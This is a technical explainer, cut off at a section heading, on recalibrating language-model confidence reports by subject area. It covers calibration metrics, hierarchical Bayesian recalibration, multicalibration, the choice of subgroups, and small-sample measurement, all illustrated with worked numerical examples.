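# Calibrating language model confidence reports by subject area: hierarchical Bayesian recalibration and multicalibration

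## What a stated confidence claims and how an overall average can mislead

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer a question and state a probability that its answer is correct. That probability is called a confidence report. An organisation that cannot check every answer by hand can use answers above some probability directly and send the rest to a human reviewer. The cutoff is called the escalation threshold. If answers reported at 90% in some field are right only 60% of the time, many wrong answers go into use without review.

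Recalibration is the usual way to correct a model's stated confidence without changing the model. It learns the correction from a calibration set, which is a sample of the model's answers marked correct or incorrect. A single correction for all subjects fixes the average but can leave large errors in particular subjects. Hierarchical Bayesian recalibration and multicalibration are both meant to reduce these errors, but they rely on different assumptions and have different guarantees.

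### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence report is to ask the model for its best guess and its confidence, stated as a probability or a phrase such as "almost certain". This works with any model that returns text, but the numbers tend to be coarse. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 75% of the stated values on a 0–100 scale fell on three numbers.

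Token probabilities offer another way to measure confidence. A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to be lower for longer answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The result reflects the probability of a string of words, which is not quite the probability that the answer is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many strings can express one answer. Training on human preferences skews the token probabilities further. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines stated confidence with token probabilities.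 Its method averages all ten digits the model might have written after "0.", weighted by their probabilities, which gives a finer number than the single digit the model wrote.

One can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. A model that has learned the answer should give it consistently, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. Agreement is also closely related to the spread of the model's probability over all possible answers, which Hu and colleagues call uncertainty and distinguish from confidence in one specific answer. A reviewer deciding whether to release an answer needs the confidence in that answer.

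These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and varied the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. The token score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the text reversed which report looked better calibrated, the stated or the token-based one, in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The models were small by current standards (the largest in a follow-up check had 72 billion parameters), so the figures may not carry over to the leading commercial systems, but the practical lesson probably does. A correction learned from one kind of report, read in one way, is not guaranteed to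 work on another. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask evaluators to always state which signal they are testing.

### Calibration and the measures around it

Write $C$ for the confidence report on an answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reports are calibrated when, for every value $p$ that occurs,

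$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p) = p.$$

When a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it reports at 90% confidence are correct. The model is overconfident at that level if fewer are correct, and underconfident if more are. Calibration describes a collection of answers, so whether a single answer is right or wrong cannot show that 90% was the wrong confidence for it.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

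$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence misses accuracy by five percentage points on average. The value depends on how the analyst draws the bins. It also has a loophole that matters a good deal here: as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, a model can push its ECE towards zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer.

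The Brier score closes part of that loophole. It is the mean squared difference between report and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (C_i - Y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. On average, a forecaster can minimise it only by giving the true probabilities. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, set out its standard split into two parts:

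$$E\bigl[(C-Y)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(C - E[Y \mid C])^2\bigr] + E\bigl[\text{Var}(Y \mid C)\bigr].$$

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is squared calibration error, which measures the gap between each reported confidence level and the share of answers correct at that level. The second is the remaining variance, which measures how mixed right and wrong answers are among those with the same reported confidence. A model can therefore have a lower Brier score than another model and still be worse calibrated.

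Discrimination is a separate property, the ability of confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+} = C^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the reported confidences, so halving them all doesn't change it but makes a well-calibrated model miscalibrated. A review scheme needs discrimination to sort the answers and calibration so that the overseer knows where to set the threshold.

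### A perfect average over four subjects

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from four subjects and reports 90% confidence in every answer. This is less artificial than it looks because models report confidence on coarse scales.

| Subject | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 600 | 570 | 95% | −5 points |
| Medicine | 300 | 255 | 85% | +5 points |
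| Mathematics | 90 | 69 | 77% | +13 points |
| Maritime law | 10 | 6 | 60% | +30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence is 90% and exactly 900 answers are correct. The ECE is therefore zero, and the model is perfectly calibrated by the definition above. Yet every subject has a calibration error. Weighted by the number of answers, these errors average 6 points in size, and they cancel in the total only because the error in history has the opposite sign from the others. The model lacks domain-conditional calibration, meaning calibration within each subject area.

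The Brier score is hardly better at revealing errors within subjects. It is 0.09, all of it remaining variance. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) further divides that variance into two parts. One part, the grouping loss, arises because answers with different chances of being right share the same reported confidence. No correction can remove the other part. If the shares in the table are the true rates, the grouping loss between subjects is the average squared subject error, 0.00475, or about 5% of the score. Maritime law, which is off by 30 points, contributes 0.0009, a change that an analyst watching the overall Brier score would probably take for noise.

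The AUROC is 0.5 because every report is the same. Replacing the 90% with each subject's own accuracy would raise it to 0.68, but only by distinguishing between subjects. All answers within history, or within maritime law, would still have the same confidence, so a reviewer could not use it to pick out the wrong ones.

If an overseer reads only answers with a stated confidence below 80%, all 1,000 answers go out unread. A user whose questions cover the four subjects in these same proportions gets one wrong answer in ten, as the stated 90% implies. A marine insurer who asks about little besides maritime law sees the same 90% and expects the same error rate, but gets four wrong answers in ten. The 570 correct history answers raise the overall average but don't help the insurer, who never sees them. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024)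 gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which a model always reports 80% confidence but is right on 65% of one user's questions and 95% of another's.

Even an overseer who sees every subject has less protection than an average gap of zero suggests, because that average depends on the mix of questions. If history and medicine swapped question volumes, the same model with the same accuracy in each subject would give 870 correct answers instead of 900, and its reports would be overconfident on average.

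Real models show the same cancellation. Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and used the agreement among its sampled answers as its confidence. Confidence tracked accuracy closely overall, but only acceptably for Americans and French people, and very badly for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that large differences between groups can remain in image and language classifiers even after the average is recalibrated.

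Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, found such opposing errors in many but not all pairings of twelve language models with four benchmarks. Difficulty is one likely cause. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report that models are overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. This matches the pattern in the table if history is the easy subject. Discrimination can also vary by subject. In Cacioli (2026), *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an AUROC of 0.712 overall but 0.485, no better than chance, in natural science.

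Correcting confidence by subject can still leave large errors within a subject. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined computer-security answers after correcting the model's confidence by topic. Among answers with 70–80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. They chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how common such differences are.

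### Two remedies

Correcting each subject separately, from its own answers, works for history, where 600 answers give a close estimate of the rate of correct answers. Maritime law has only ten answers, so a different result on one of them would have moved the estimate by ten percentage points. The subjects that most need correction may be the ones with the least data.

Hierarchical Bayesian recalibration gives each subject its own correction but assumes that all the corrections come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the whole calibration set. History has plenty of answers, so its estimate stays close to its own rate. The estimate for maritime law falls somewhere between its own 60% and the rate the other subjects suggest. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage, and it is weaker when the data show larger differences between subjects. Manggala and colleagues use a model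 of this type for language model confidence, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools information across the subdomains within a larger domain. Pooling helps most where data are scarce. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which corrects the scores that language models give when they grade other texts, starts from five human-scored examples per grading rubric, too few to fit any rubric on its own. A hierarchical model also gives a range around each corrected probability. But if the assumption of a common distribution fails because maritime law is unlike everything else the model answers, pooling pulls its estimate towards the wrong value, and the range may be too narrow to reveal the error.

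Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not assume that subjects resemble each other. The user lists the groups that matter, and multicalibration requires calibration at every confidence level within each of them. A group is any set of question-answer pairs defined by a yes-or-no attribute, and groups may overlap. In an example from Detommaso and colleagues, one question belongs both to mathematics and to the questions that need high-school knowledge. A typical algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest mismatch, weighted by how many answers it affects, shifts the reports there to match the share correct, and repeats until every group is within a set tolerance. With enough data, the resulting guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the data look like, provided that new questions come from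 the same source as the calibration set. But it covers only the listed groups, and the usual definition allows a rare group a larger error than a common one, which can be too wide an allowance to be useful for a subject that makes up one answer in a hundred.

An overseer who receives a maritime-law answer with a stated confidence of 90% has to decide whether to trust it or send it to review. Hierarchical recalibration would provide a lower number with a range around it, which is sound if the subjects really are related in the way the statistical model assumes. Multicalibration would provide a number with a guarantee that doesn't need this assumption but is of little use for a group of ten answers. Both numbers estimate how often similar answers are right, not the chance that this particular answer is right. The question is which method can support the overseer's decision, for which subjects,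 and with how many labelled answers.

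## Choosing the subject areas and subgroups to cover

Both methods need a list of groups, and neither offers any guarantee for a group missing from it. In a small example from Fedorova and colleagues, three kinds of answer are equally common, and the third kind has a reported 20% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%. The algorithm checks only one group, which contains the other two kinds, so it corrects those and leaves the third at 20%. A marine insurer has a similar problem if the list includes law but not maritime law. The guarantee then holds for law as a whole, and the insurer's questions may be a small and untypical part of that.

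### One subject per answer, or overlapping groups

In a partition, every answer belongs to exactly one subject. Manggala and colleagues write this as a fixed mapping $\beta$ that sends each question and its answer to one of a finite set of cells. Calibration then means that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p,\ \beta = s) = p$$

for every cell $s$ and every confidence level $p$. If $\beta$ sends everything to the same cell, this is ordinary calibration. With overlapping groups, each group has its own yes-or-no function $g$, and the requirement becomes

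$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p,\ g = 1) = p$$

for every $g$ on the list. A question about a medical regulation can then count under both medicine and law.

A partition is easier to work with because each cell can have its own correction without affecting the others. The simplest hierarchical model needs one because it gives each answer the correction of one subject. But a partition by subject misses attributes that cut across subjects. Detommaso and colleagues contrast questions about US state capitals with requests for citations to papers in functional analysis. A model's errors on these two kinds of request could cancel, just as they do between subjects.

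Suppose that 210 of the 1,000 questions in the running example ask for a citation.

| Subject | Asks for a citation: correct | Share | Does not ask: correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 80 of 100 | 80% | 490 of 500 | 98% |
| Medicine | 70 of 100 | 70% | 185 of 200 | 92.5% |
| Mathematics | none | – | 69 of 90 | 77% |
| Maritime law | 6 of 10 | 60% | none | – |
| All | 156 of 210 | 74% | 744 of 790 | 94% |

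The model reports 90% confidence on all of them. A correction by subject would raise confidence for history to 95%, which is right for history as a whole but widens the error on history citations from 10 points to 15. Adding "asks for a citation" to the list of groups reveals this error, and the group's 210 answers are enough for a fairly close estimate.

The table also gives some reason to doubt what the running example seemed to show about maritime law. All ten of the example's questions ask for a citation, so the answers cannot show whether the model is bad at maritime law or only at citations. In history and medicine together, 150 of 200 citation answers are correct, or 75%, and at that rate six right out of ten would be unremarkable.

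One could keep a partition by crossing the attributes. Four subjects and two values of the citation attribute make eight cells, two of them empty here. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells. Four subjects and ten yes-or-no attributes make 4,096 cells, four times the number of answers, while a list of overlapping groups needs only 14 entries.

When groups overlap, correcting one can change another. Lowering the confidence of citation answers also changes the average confidence for history, so the algorithm has to check history again. Listing "medicine" and "asks for a citation" as separate groups also does not ensure calibration on medical citations, because overconfidence there can cancel against underconfidence in the rest of medicine and in other subjects' citations. A hospital that relies on medical citations should list them as a separate group.

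### Subject labels, clusters and trees

The easiest groups to obtain are the subject labels that come with many benchmarks, the standard question sets on which researchers test models. For example, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, has separate labels for high-school and college chemistry. The labels are easy to understand and check, but they follow an exam syllabus rather than the needs of the people who will rely on the answers. A user's question also has no label until a person or classifier assigns one. Detommaso and colleagues had a language model merge the MMLU subjects into fewer, broader categories, then refined the result by hand. Their categories include law, which is too broad to help the marine insurer, and "miscellaneous", which is too vague to describe most users' questions.

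When questions have no labels, an analyst can group them by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Fedorova and colleagues compressed each embedding to 20 numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping groups of points. They chose the number of groups, between 2 and 60, using a statistical criterion that penalises complexity, and got 39 groups for MMLU. They assigned a question to every group for which its membership probability reached a set cutoff, and 37.7% of the questions belonged to more than one group.

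These clusters matched subjects fairly well. One of them held 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions in the evaluation set and 28 of the 31 college ones. This also shows the method's weakness for this purpose, since the algorithm merges similar subjects even when they need to be kept separate. A rare subject such as maritime law could easily end up inside a larger cluster. The clusters are named afterwards, based on typical keywords and a reading of some of the questions.

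Clusters also depend on the questions used to form them. When Fedorova and colleagues learned a correction on MMLU and applied it to TriviaQA, the version with topic clusters had a worse Brier score (0.272) than a single correction without groups (0.259).

Detommaso and colleagues added the model's confidence score to the embedding before clustering, so that answers in a cluster would be similar in accuracy as well as meaning. These clusters may be better for finding errors, but they no longer match subjects exactly. Two questions on the same point of law can fall into different clusters because the model's confidence score was higher for one answer.

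Manggala and colleagues use a kd-tree to partition question-answer pairs into groups. They embed each question together with its answer using DistilBERT, a small language model, which gives 768 numbers per pair. The tree splits the pairs in two by one of these numbers, splits each part by another, and continues to a depth the analyst sets. The cells at the bottom of the tree are the groups.

Depth is the most important choice. At depth zero there is one cell, which gives ordinary calibration, and each further level can double the number of cells. Their MMLU data had 13,869 pairs, of which 60%, or about 8,300, were used to learn the correction. Eight equal cells would hold about 1,040 pairs each. With 128 equal cells, each would hold about 65, only 15 more than the 50 they mention as a minimum for estimating accuracy at one confidence level.

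They chose the depth that made the corrected confidence most useful for deciding which answers to give and which to withhold. That is sensible for performance, but it doesn't ensure that the cells are meaningful to users, and they acknowledge that the guarantee's value to users depends largely on how the mapping divides the questions. A new question can also fall outside every cell, and it then gets the correction learned from the whole calibration set. This was rare in their tests but may happen more often in use, because the mapping stays fixed while people ask about new topics.

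### Questions about the prompt and about the reasoning

A language model can also sort questions into groups. Detommaso and colleagues suggest asking it whether a question needs at least high-school knowledge, involves mathematics, or is ambiguous. Each yes-or-no question defines a group that is easy to understand, as would "Does this ask for a citation?" The only formal condition is that membership must be knowable when the model answers, so groups can depend on information about the user as well as the text of the question. "Questions that are hard for the model" would not qualify if they could be identified only from the correct answers.

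Using a model to assign subject labels adds computation and delay to every answer, and the labels are only as good as the model. Detommaso and colleagues had a model draw up a list of 23 categories and then asked it which of them each question fell into. Some categories, such as "Problem Solving" and "Analytical Reasoning", are so close that two careful people would probably sort the same questions differently. Calibration then holds for the questions that the model labels as medicine, which may not be quite the same as the questions that are about medicine. The harm from this mismatch can be modest, though. When they calibrated on the model's own topic labels and checked the result against the true MMLU topics, their preferred algorithm reduced calibration error in 15 of 16 topics, all except "miscellaneous".

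Fedorova and colleagues asked their questions about the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, instead of about the prompt. The ten diagnostic questions include whether this text expresses uncertainty, seriously weighs two or more answers, retracts an earlier claim or checks a key step. The definitions are narrow. For example, the word "wait" counts as a self-correction only if a revision follows. A separate model, Gemma4-31B, answered the questions from the reasoning text alone. It did not see the original question, the confidence score or whether the answer was correct, so the outcome could not influence how it assigned the groups.

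The computer-security answers from the previous section, which looked well calibrated at 70–80% confidence after a correction by topic, show why such groups can matter. The published percentages imply 87 answers, 65 of them correct. In 34 cases the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, and 17 of those answers were right, at a mean confidence of 75.6%. Of the other 53 answers, 48 were right, at a mean confidence of 76.4%. The overall gap, in percentage points, is the weighted average of the gaps in the two groups:

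$$\tfrac{34}{87}(75.6 - 50.0) + \tfrac{53}{87}(76.4 - 90.6) \approx 10.0 - 8.6 = 1.4.$$

An overseer who releases everything above 70% would release all 87 answers, 22 of them wrong. Sending the 34 answers to a reviewer would catch 17 of the 22 errors.

Thirty-four answers are a small sample, but even with a 95% margin of error, their accuracy is between a third and two thirds, well below 76%. The pattern is not confined to computer security. Fedorova and colleagues show six MMLU topics after applying only a single overall correction to answers with initial confidence of 90–100%. In all six, confidence remained too high where the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low where it did not.

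Groups based on the model's written reasoning have different weaknesses from topics. The reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, according to several studies that Fedorova and colleagues cite, but their method only needs the wording to have some statistical relationship to the errors. A new version of the model that writes differently could break that relationship, and an organisation that cannot see the reasoning cannot form the groups. A much smaller labelling model, Qwen3-4B, produced groups that helped less but still improved on topics alone. Groups based on simple features, such as the length of the reasoning and the density of words like "perhaps", also improved on topics alone.

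### Groups that an algorithm finds

All of these methods except clustering and the kd-tree require someone to know which subgroups to check. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that Meta has used on hundreds of its prediction models. The user names features, such as age and country, and the algorithm looks for regions where predictions are miscalibrated. It uses decision trees that take the current prediction as an additional input, so a branch can isolate, say, people in one country with predictions above 0.8. It then corrects the predictions and repeats the search until further rounds stop helping.

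Tax and colleagues avoid hand-made lists because many engineers at Meta struggled to define the groups they ought to protect, and because changes in law or policy can alter the definitions later. But their method's default settings require at least 160 examples at the end of each branch, so neither the 10 maritime-law answers nor the 90 in mathematics could form a region of their own. The method also doesn't remove the need for people to specify groups. It had the lowest error on 10 of 11 datasets when measured on a very large set of automatically generated groups, but on only 5 when measured on groups that people had specified in advance. Tax and colleagues also did not try it on text, where someone would first have to decide what the features are.

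Related research searches directly for groups of similar errors, called slices. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on a person to confirm that an example belongs to a slice, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks the slices it finds, because there can be too many to analyse. These searches select groups because the model did badly on them in one sample, and some of that poor performance will be due to chance. An analyst needs new answers from the model to estimate how much.

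### Groups to protect and groups that only help prediction

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for putting a group on the list. Some groups are externally important, meaning that calibration within them is itself a requirement, as in medicine, where people may act on a wrong answer. Others are internally important, meaning that including them may make the predictions more accurate even if nobody needs a guarantee for the group itself, such as "answers whose reasoning weighs several options".

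They define internal importance in terms of a multicalibration algorithm, of the kind described earlier, that runs on the protected groups alone. An additional set of groups is internally important if, at some step, it allows a larger correction than any protected group, or if errors above the tolerance remain within it at the end. They prove that additional groups can lower the Brier score only if the groups are internally important.

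Meeting it is not enough. In the example with three kinds of answer, suppose the true chances of being right are 100%, 0% and 60%, and the reports are 20%, 80% and 20%. With only the group that contains the first two kinds, the algorithm ends at 100%, 0% and 20%. If we add a group that contains all three kinds, the largest available correction raises all the 20% reports to 80%, the average accuracy of the first and third kinds. All three kinds then have the same report, and the algorithm stops because the remaining errors are within the tolerance set for the example. The mean squared distance from the true chances is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group. Even with a stricter tolerance, no later correction could separate the first two kinds, because they now share a report and belong to the same groups.

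A helper group belongs on the list only if it improves predictions on answers not used in the fitting, while a protected group stays even if it improves nothing. Helper groups also can't replace protected ones. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Fedorova and colleagues found that calibrating on the reasoning groups alone left a squared calibration error of 0.192 in the worst topic, about twice the 0.090 that remained when they calibrated on topics.

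### Fixing the list before looking at results

Settling the list of groups before anyone compares confidence with correctness reduces two risks. An analyst who has already seen the results may "correct" groups that appear miscalibrated only by chance. Among 100 groups with no real miscalibration, about five will fail a test at the usual 5% level. The analyst may also drop or redefine a group in which the method performs badly.

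1. The people who answer for the consequences name the protected groups. In a hospital that might be the clinical lead, and at a marine insurer the head of claims, together with some of the staff who use the answers. The team that builds the recalibration can advise but should not decide, since it has an interest in a list on which its method looks good. For each subject, the questions are how much harm a wrong answer does, whether anyone would notice before the harm occurs, and whether some users ask about little else. The last of these puts maritime law on the list despite its ten answers.

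2. Someone writes each group down as a yes-or-no rule, with a few borderline cases decided in advance. Two people apply the rule to the same sample of questions, and if they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting. If a model will assign the labels in use, it should label the same sample, so that its mistakes are known.

3. The analyst counts how many answers fall into each group and each important combination, without looking at which are correct. If a protected group is too small, the organisation can collect more answers or send that whole subject to reviewers for now. Merging it into a larger subject would make the numbers look better and leave its users without protection.

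4. The analyst adds helper groups. Clusters, trees and cutoffs that come from data need a sample of their own. Manggala and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset to build the tree, and Fedorova and colleagues also fixed their topic groups on a separate sample before calibrating.

5. The organisation records the final list with a date, the reason for each protected group, and the exact version of any model that assigns membership. It also includes a group for everything that fits nowhere else. Only then does the analyst compare confidence with correctness.

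People will still notice new problems after that, and they should. If the results lead someone to propose a new group, it goes on the next version of the list, and the evidence for it has to come from answers that nobody had examined when the group was proposed.

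## Measuring calibration in each subject area

An organisation that wants to know how well calibrated a model is in its own subjects will probably have to measure this itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. The measurement needs only a confidence report and a correctness label for each answer, but chance alone can produce large gaps between confidence and accuracy in a subject with few answers.

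### From questions to a gap with a margin of error

Before asking the model any questions, the analyst fixes the model version, the prompt wording and the rule for extracting confidence from the reply. If any of these changed partway through, the effect could be mistaken for a difference between subject areas. Cacioli, for example, asked every model for an answer letter and then a number from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain), using a fixed format and a new conversation for each question.

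The questions should be a random sample of what users ask in each subject. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 questions across all subjects contains only ten on maritime law. Drawing equal numbers from each subject avoids such small samples, and the analyst can later weight the subjects by how often users ask about them. The people who label the answers should not see the model's confidence, because someone who knows that the model was 95% sure may look less hard for a mistake.

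For each subject, the analyst then subtracts the share correct from the mean confidence. A positive gap means overconfidence. If every answer has the same reported confidence, all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the share correct, $\hat p$, among $n$ answers. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence.}$$

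| Subject | Correct | 95% interval for share correct | Gap at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 570 of 600 | 93% to 96% | −6 to −3 points |
| Medicine | 255 of 300 | 81% to 89% | +1 to +9 points |
| Mathematics | 69 of 90 | 67% to 84% | +6 to +23 points |
| Maritime law | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | +7 to +59 points |

Six right out of ten is fairly good evidence that 90% is too high for maritime law. A model that is right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right in only 1.3% of samples of ten. But an analyst who tests four subjects needs stronger evidence for each, and the usual correction lowers the cutoff from 5% to 1.25%, which this result just misses. Ten answers are also too few to show whether the model's true accuracy in maritime law is 40% or 80%, or whether it is any worse there than in mathematics.

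The 300 medical answers are enough to show that the model is overconfident in medicine, but not that it is overconfident enough to matter. A gap of one point would hardly affect a review scheme, while a gap of nine points would make the actual error rate nearly twice what a user expects.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the danger of small samples. It reports a "local calibration breakdown" in cases where signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression conflict, with 72.8% mean confidence and 44.4% accuracy. That accuracy is four correct out of nine, which gives a Wilson interval of 19% to 73%, just wide enough to include the mean confidence. The condition was also the worst of several.

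When confidence varies between answers, an approximate 95% interval for the mean difference between confidence and outcome is that mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences across the $n$ answers. This assumes a reasonably large sample of independent answers. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, asked the models each question in several option orders and languages, and computed intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating each reply as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

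### Why small subjects look badly calibrated

ECE tends to be higher for subjects with fewer answers, even if the model is equally well calibrated in all of them. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time in every subject. In a sample of ten answers, it will often get eight or ten right instead of nine. These errors would cancel if averaged over many samples, but ECE uses their absolute size, so it averages 7 percentage points for samples of ten and only 1 point for samples of 600. A table of ECE by subject would therefore make maritime law, with ten answers, look about seven times worse than history, with 600.

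For a calibrated model with $n$ answers in one bin, the average error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which increases the error. With 250 answers spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 6 points. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on sample size and the unreliability of sparsely filled bins among the faults of ECE. An analyst can estimate how much ECE chance alone would produce by simulating right and wrong answers a thousand times, treating each reported confidence as the true probability of a right answer, and computing the ECE each time. The measured ECE is good evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated values.

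The estimated cumulative calibration error, or ECCE, avoids bins altogether. The analyst sorts the answers by confidence, adds up the differences between outcome and confidence over every run of consecutive answers, and takes the largest total in absolute size:

$$\text{ECCE} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{1 \le i \le j \le n}\left|\sum_{k=i}^{j}\bigl(Y_{(k)} - C_{(k)}\bigr)\right|.$$

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that, in large samples, binned measures need far more data than cumulative ones to detect the same miscalibration reliably. ECCE can still be above zero by chance, so Tax and colleagues also divide it by the scale of random variation in a calibrated model,

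$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_k(1-C_k)}.$$

The ECCE measures how large the error is, and the ratio measures how strong the evidence for it is. In their example, two models both have an ECCE of 0.05, but this is 20σ for one model and 2σ for the other, so the second model's error could be due to chance. In the running example, every answer has the same confidence, so each subject is a single run and its ECCE equals the size of its gap.

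| Subject | ECCE | σ | ECCE divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.050 | 0.012 | 4.1 |
| Medicine | 0.050 | 0.017 | 2.9 |
| Mathematics | 0.133 | 0.032 | 4.2 |
| Maritime law | 0.300 | 0.095 | 3.2 |

History and medicine have errors of the same size, but the evidence is stronger for history because it has twice as many answers. Maritime law has by far the largest error, but the evidence for it is weaker than for history. Tax and colleagues summarise multicalibration error by the largest ratio over all groups. Here the largest ratio is 4.2, for mathematics, so an overseer who saw only this summary would not learn about the 30-point error in maritime law.

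A ratio of about 2 is weak evidence, since a calibrated model with varied confidences has an average ratio of about 1.6. The ratio also exaggerates the evidence in very small samples. In maritime law, for example, the 3.2σ result would have a probability of about 0.2% if the errors followed a normal distribution, but its exact probability is 1.3%.

### Labels from another model, missing confidences and averages

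Marking free-text answers by hand is slow, so many analysts use another language model as a judge. Suppose the judge accepts 98% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. In history, where the true accuracy is 95%, the measured accuracy is 94.6%. In maritime law, where the true accuracy is 60%, the measured accuracy is 71%, which reduces the apparent overconfidence from 30 points to 19. A lenient judge therefore hides more overconfidence in subjects where the model makes more mistakes.

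*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports an example in which Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were almost equally accurate on a set of mathematics questions, at 73.8% and 73.5%. Mistral Large, used as the judge, gave estimates of 77.6% and 82.2%. The interval for the difference between these estimates excluded zero, so an analyst would have concluded that Qwen was better.

One correction needs true labels for a random part of the sample. If $J$ is the judge's label, $N$ the number of answers it marked and $n$ the number that people marked as well, the corrected accuracy is

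$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - J_j).$$

A refined version of this method reduced the difference between Gemma and Qwen to 0.9 points, with an interval about 14 points wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that uncorrected tests can be unsafe even when the judge agrees closely with humans, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Each subject needs its own human labels because the judge may be more lenient in some subjects than in others. It is simpler to have a person mark all ten maritime-law answers.

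Missing confidences can also create a false result. Cacioli's first version reported that GPT-oss-120B had unusually variable confidence and an AUROC of 0.530, barely better than chance. But for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers, the software found no stated confidence in the reply and inserted 50. Cacioli withdrew the claim. The AUROC on the 518 usable answers is 0.800. These answers are not a random sample, because the share of inserted values varied by subject, from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall.

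Leaving out missing values would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores a refusal or unreadable reply as a random guess with 25% confidence. Most refusals were on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, often for copyright reasons, so leaving them out would affect one category much more than the others. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes a combination of model, dataset and prompt only if at least 80% of its confidences are readable. In a review scheme, an answer without a readable confidence should go to a person. The analyst can then measure calibration on the remaining answers and report the missing share for each subject.

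The average size of the gap also depends on the weighting. In the running example, it is 6 points if every answer counts equally and 13 points if every subject does. The first average describes the typical answer. The second gives more weight to small subjects, where the model may be poorly calibrated, but it is less precise because ten maritime-law answers count as much as 600 history answers.

### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

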